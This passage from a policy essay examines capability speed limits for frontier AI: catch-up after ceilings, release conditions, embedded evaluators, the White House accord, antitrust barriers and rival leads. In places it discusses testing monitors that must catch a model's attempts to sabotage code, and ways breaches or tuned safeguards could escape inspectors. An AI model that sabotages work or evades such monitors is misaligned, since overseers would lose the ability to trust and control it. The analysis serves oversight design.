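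Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a late product can lose a company customers even if its research hardly slows. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors didn't seem worried.

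A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky, because someone inside the company would probably speak up. Outsiders can't settle this without Anthropic's original training schedule.

The pause on releases, by contrast, protects the public from misuse of a new model but puts no ceiling on what Anthropic builds. If research continues, the gap between the company's internal and public models will widen. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

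### What piles up behind a ceiling

The difference between six weeks and 2 to 3 days arises because the developer catches up as soon as the ceiling lifts, using the methods, data and chips it accumulated under the ceiling.

In an invented example, a developer starts with a capability score of 50 and would normally gain 6 points a quarter. While a ceiling limits the developer, research on smaller models still adds 4 points a quarter to what it could build. The table compares three ceilings. The first stays at 50 for a year and then ends. The second and third both rise 3 points a quarter for a year, after which the second ends and the third rises 6 points a quarter.

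| Month | What the developer could build while a ceiling applies | Freeze, then no ceiling | 3 a quarter, then no ceiling | 3 a quarter, then 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 53 |
| 6 | 58 | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| 9 | 62 | 50 | 59 | 59 |
| 12 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 62 |
| 15 | 70 | | | 68 |
| 18 | 74 | | | 74 |
| Largest step | | 16 | 7 | 6 |

The freeze ends in a jump of 16 points, nearly three times the developer's normal quarterly gain. A developer that stopped work during its tests could cross a threshold 15 points away before the next round. Small steps during the year shrink the jump to 7 points. If the steps continue afterwards, the developer never moves faster than its normal pace, and the backlog is gone by month 18.

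The twelve-month freeze delayed the developer by only four months, because research behind the ceiling continued at two thirds of its normal speed. After a year the developer was at 66, whereas without a ceiling it would have been at 74. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause produces a delay only 5 to 7% as long as the pause itself, which is what one would expect if nearly everything except the one training run continued.

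A backlog takes a long time to clear if the ceiling rises only slightly faster than research adds new gains. If the ceiling rises by s points a quarter and research adds g, a backlog of b points takes b / (s − g) quarters to clear. With the ceiling rising 6 points a quarter, the 16-point backlog from the full year's freeze would take 16 / (6 − 4) = 8 quarters. If s is no larger than g, the backlog never clears, and the regulator has to keep the ceiling, slow the research as well, or accept a jump when the ceiling is lifted.

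Limits also need to account for computing power that builds up during a freeze. If a developer's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, its first training run after a two-year freeze could use more than six times as much as its last run before the freeze. A rule that each run may use at most twice as much as the last tested run would spread that increase over three runs, with tests in between.

Milestone ceilings carry a greater risk of catch-up than dated ones because nobody knows how long they will last. If a monitoring problem takes two years to solve, developers will have two years of unused progress when the ceiling rises. Reaching the milestone should therefore raise the ceiling by one step rather than remove it. Pachocki's successive limits would work this way if the standard set a minimum time between them. Without that minimum, a developer that had already met the next few milestones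 could move up several steps in a week.

### A release condition that someone can check

OpenAI's condition for resuming in September referred to its own confidence, which no outsider can test. Anthropic's condition refers to its satisfaction with its progress. Pachocki's example is better because it names something to build, but a poor successor to today's monitors would still be a successor. To be checkable, a condition has to include:

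- the ceiling now in force, the next one, and how to measure both;
- a test of the safeguard, with a pass mark fixed before anyone sees the results;
- the people who run the test and the person or body that decides, neither of them answerable to the developer's management;
- a deadline for the decision, and what happens if the evidence is unclear;
- the findings that would bring the ceiling back down.

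Suppose the safeguard is a monitor that must catch at least 95% of a model's attempts to sabotage code. If it catches every attempt in the test, assessors need 59 attempts to be 95% confident that it meets the standard, or 299 if the standard is 99%. The attempts must be varied and independent, since 59 versions of one trick show only that the monitor can catch that trick. The condition must also limit false alarms, or a monitor that flags everything will pass. If a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms a day, far more than its staff could investigate.

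A monitor that works on a model at 60 may fail on one at 70, but the ceiling prohibits building the model at 70 until the monitor has passed its test. The regulator can allow one such model to be built for testing only, kept isolated and not used in research. That gives direct evidence, but it means creating a model the ceiling was meant to prevent, and someone could steal it. Otherwise assessors have to test the monitor on several weaker models and extrapolate. If it catches 99% of attempts at 54, 98% at 57 and 97% at 60, a prediction for 63 is fairly reasonable, but a prediction for 76 is close to a guess.

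## Verifying compliance and handling rivals who do not slow down

A speed limit depends on facts that only the developer has, such as how its unreleased models score, who has used them and what its chips are doing. What an inspector needs to see varies with the form of the limit:

| Limit | What an inspector checks | How a breach could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year on a capability index | Scores of all internal models, under fixed test conditions | The company leaves its best model off the list |
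| Waiting period | Which projects used a new model, and from what date | Staff use an earlier checkpoint or a customer's account |
| Compute cap | Workload logs and a count of the company's chips | Research runs on undeclared machines |
| Ceiling with a safety milestone | Models built so far and test results for the safeguard | The company tunes the safeguard to the test |

Someone who tests only the finished model, shortly before release, can check almost none of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo's business is testing models, and it wants to work inside the companies, so it has an interest in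 this conclusion. The argument is still sound for a speed limit, because the limit applies to models long before their release.

### Inspectors inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei wants them to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

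US bank supervisors have powers that no AI evaluator has. By law, a bank must let them in and show them its records. Their agencies can order changes, impose fines and remove managers. Even these powers aren't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

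Anthropic's arrangement with independent evaluators began on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR now has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. The other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions.

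*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted.

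The objection that METR depends on Anthropic looks weaker since November, when METR published its finding that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. A reviewer under Anthropic's control would probably not have published that. The objection that METR lacks authority still holds, because it can't stop a training run, even if its findings can embarrass Anthropic.

Redaction is a particular problem for a speed limit because an inspector needs compute and training information to measure speed, and Anthropic gives both as examples of what it can't publish. A rule could require the evaluator to publish a short verdict, which the company may not edit, stating whether the company complied, by what margin and with what uncertainty. This would tell rivals very little about the company's methods.

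Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a method that would suit compliance checks. The developer makes a specific safety claim, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove it and report the result publicly. Under a waiting period, the developer might claim that nobody used a certain model for capability research before 1 March. Apollo warns that the method may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

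OpenAI has not gone as far as Anthropic. Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

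Inspections also need to be backed by penalties. Suppose breaking the limit is worth $500 million to a company, and inspectors catch one breach in four. The penalty would then have to exceed $2 billion to make cheating unprofitable. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A company that is selling shares or depends on a reputation for safety has more to lose than the fine, but this is a weaker deterrent for companies that care less about their reputation.

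### The White House accord

The closest thing to an industry-wide commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. President Trump signed it with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI in general.) webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. Each company is to have four layers of control:

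1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

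The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

None of the four layers concerns speed, so a company could satisfy all of them while doubling its rate of progress. The accord also doesn't entitle evaluators to the same access as an employee. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible even though the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The third layer could still help with pacing, because an auditor already checking a company's controls could also check a speed limit.

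*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed but described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

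### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed on how capable their next models could be, or when to train them, a court might treat them as a cartel limiting what its members sell. In clear cases executives can go to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

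Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap bids led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Approval from officials doesn't help much either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that oil companies had no immunity even if, as they claimed, the government had known about and supported their scheme. So the accord doesn't protect companies that use their regular meetings to agree on a speed limit.

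Courts are more tolerant of technical standards, and companies can usually agree on test methods or share warnings about incidents. It is uncertain how a court would treat a safety standard that also slows down the companies adopting it. This uncertainty may be part of what Amodei means when he calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

Companies have several safer routes. Each can decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did with its 14-day waiting period. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated an invitation to collude as illegal even when nobody accepts it. Companies may lobby jointly for a law. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, although its answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act provides a legal defence for voluntary agreements that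 the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. The simplest solution is a law that imposes the same limit on each company separately, because companies then don't need to agree on anything with their rivals.

### What Washington can require now

Most federal oversight of frontier models is voluntary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework for government reviews of advanced models. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. They briefed the large companies on it at the White House on 4 August (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*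 points out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

The government can also use compulsory powers for this purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. But export law governs who may receive a technology, so it is a poor tool for controlling how fast a company improves models in its own data centres. Agencies can also punish false statements to consumers or investors, so a company's published speed commitment has some legal force.

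Amodei's outline for legislation would fill much of this gap. It has five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess each new frontier model at the start of training and of internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
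4. **A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.** The suggested form is a waiting period.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** This principle covers development more broadly, and Amodei's preferred method is to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching gains in safety.

The government could block commercial releases, internal use and training where the risk to the public is unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the first three principles outright.

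Congress has not adopted anything like this. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that in June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework. The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

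### How much delay a lead can buy

A limit that only careful developers obey may do little good, because the others eventually get to the front.

How soon this happens depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the leader is M months ahead, both developers have been moving at the same speed, and the leader slows to a share r of that speed. The follower catches up after

M / (1 − r)

months.

| Leader's new speed | 3-month lead lasts | 6-month lead lasts |
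|---|---|---|
| 80% of the old speed | 15 months | 30 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months |
| Full stop | 3 months | 6 months |

In every row, by the time the follower catches up, the leader has delayed its own progress by exactly its original lead. At 80% speed, for example, the leader loses a fifth of 15 months, which is 3 months. A leader can therefore choose when to use up its lead, but it can't delay its progress by more than that lead without falling behind.

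Current leads are short. The top US companies may have no lead over one another, since GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index within about a week of Fable's release. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in hacking ability. These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's best internal model has been about two months ahead of its public one, which would widen the three-month gap to five, but Chinese companies may also be holding back better models.

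A single US company can therefore delay almost no time before a domestic rival passes it. A law that slowed all US companies equally would remove that problem, leaving the US lead over China, perhaps three to seven months, as the relevant limit. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months, which could use up most or all of that lead, and that a 15% compute cap would cause a one-year delay, which would exceed it. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would also exceed it.

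### Followers who copy the leader

Followers may advance more slowly without a leader to learn from, but the calculation assumes they would advance just as fast. A follower can train its models on the outputs of a leader's public model, read published research, hire the leader's staff or steal its methods. Just knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to spend its money.

Suppose a follower makes a points of progress a year on its own and gains an extra k points a year for each point by which it trails. Its speed is then

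a + kD,

where D is the gap. In an invented case, the leader gains 30 points a year and the follower would gain 15 alone. With k = 2, the gap settles at 7.5 points, because the follower then moves at 15 + 2 × 7.5 = 30 points a year. That gap is a three-month lead. The table compares this follower with one that has the same gap but makes all 30 points a year by itself.

| Leader's new speed, points a year | Independent follower catches up after | Copying follower catches up after |
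|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 months | Never; the gap shrinks towards 2.5 points |
| 10 | 4.5 months | 8.3 months |
| 0 | 3 months | 4.2 months |

The leader can slow by a third indefinitely and stay ahead of the follower that copies it. If the leader stops and the follower passes it, the follower has nobody left to copy and falls back to 15 points a year. After one year, the best model anywhere is about 10 points better than at the start, compared with 30 if nobody had slowed. If the follower works independently, the best model still improves by 22.5 points. Slowing the leader therefore also slows developers who draw on its work, by an amount that depends on a.

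Nobody has measured a or k for any real developer. A steady gap between US and Chinese models could result from heavy copying or from two independent efforts moving at the same speed. One company's pause is a poor test, because followers can copy another leader that is still releasing models.

A leader can reduce copying by tightening security and withholding its methods. If it halves the copying rate k to 1 while slowing to 20 points a year, the gap settles at 5 points, which is still a three-month lead at that speed. Export controls on chips slow the progress the follower can make without copying. Both measures let the leader slow down more while keeping the same lead.

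### Whether to slow down alone

Opponents of unilateral slowing care most about who builds the first very dangerous system. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds that system first, a careless one has a 20% chance, and the careful one has a 70% chance of being first. The overall risk is 9.5%. If slowing down cuts the careful developer's risk to 3% but lowers its chance of being first to 40%, the overall risk rises to 13.2%. With these invented figures, slowing down helps only if the careful developer keeps at least about a 62% chance of being first. The calculation leaves out any benefit from delaying the careless developer, which could be large if that developer copies the careful one.

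Amodei accepts part of this argument. Anthropic's strategy has been to show that responsible practices can succeed commercially, so that rivals adopt them, and Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company. But Amodei also acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, which supports slowing the leader. The proposed answer is to slow down at home, keep export controls to protect the US lead, and seek coordination with China. The last two are in some tension, because export controls could give Beijing a reason to negotiate or convince it that the United States only wants to stay ahead.

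Lifland expects the safety work to take longer than any US lead would last, and concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland reads Amodei as hoping to make the risk very small mainly through domestic measures, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. They disagree mainly about how long the alignment work will take. If it took only six months, the current US lead might be long enough.

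If negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, Lifland would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China" and try to slow China down. This fallback is fairly close to Amodei's plan. It requires an accurate estimate of the lead over China, and the estimates above range from three to seven months. A government that planned for a seven-month lead but had only three months would discover the error too late, so it should plan its slowdown around the lowest credible estimate.

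The prospects for a deal are mixed. In September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down wider cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a public campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI.

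Rival states have accepted resident inspectors before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They were looking for missiles, which are too large to hide in a car. Chips and power stations are also hard to hide, so a limit on computing power is probably the easiest kind to verify between countries. Better training methods are harder to track because a single researcher can memorize one and take it elsewhere.
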